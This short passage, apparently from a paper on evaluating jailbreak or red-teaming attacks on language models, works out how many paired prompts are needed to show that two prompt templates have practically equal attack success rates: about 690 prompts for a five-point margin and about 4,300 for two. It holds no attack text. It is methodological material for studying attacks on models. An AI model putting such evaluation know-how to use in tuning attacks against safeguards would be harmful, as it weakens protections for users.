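Showing that the template makes no practical difference takes many prompts. Suppose the two templates have the same true ASR, but 20% of prompts succeed with only one of them. To have an 80% chance of showing that the ASRs differ by less than five percentage points, a researcher would need about 690 prompts, each sent with both templates. For a margin of two points, she would need about 4,300, far more than the usual public test sets contain.
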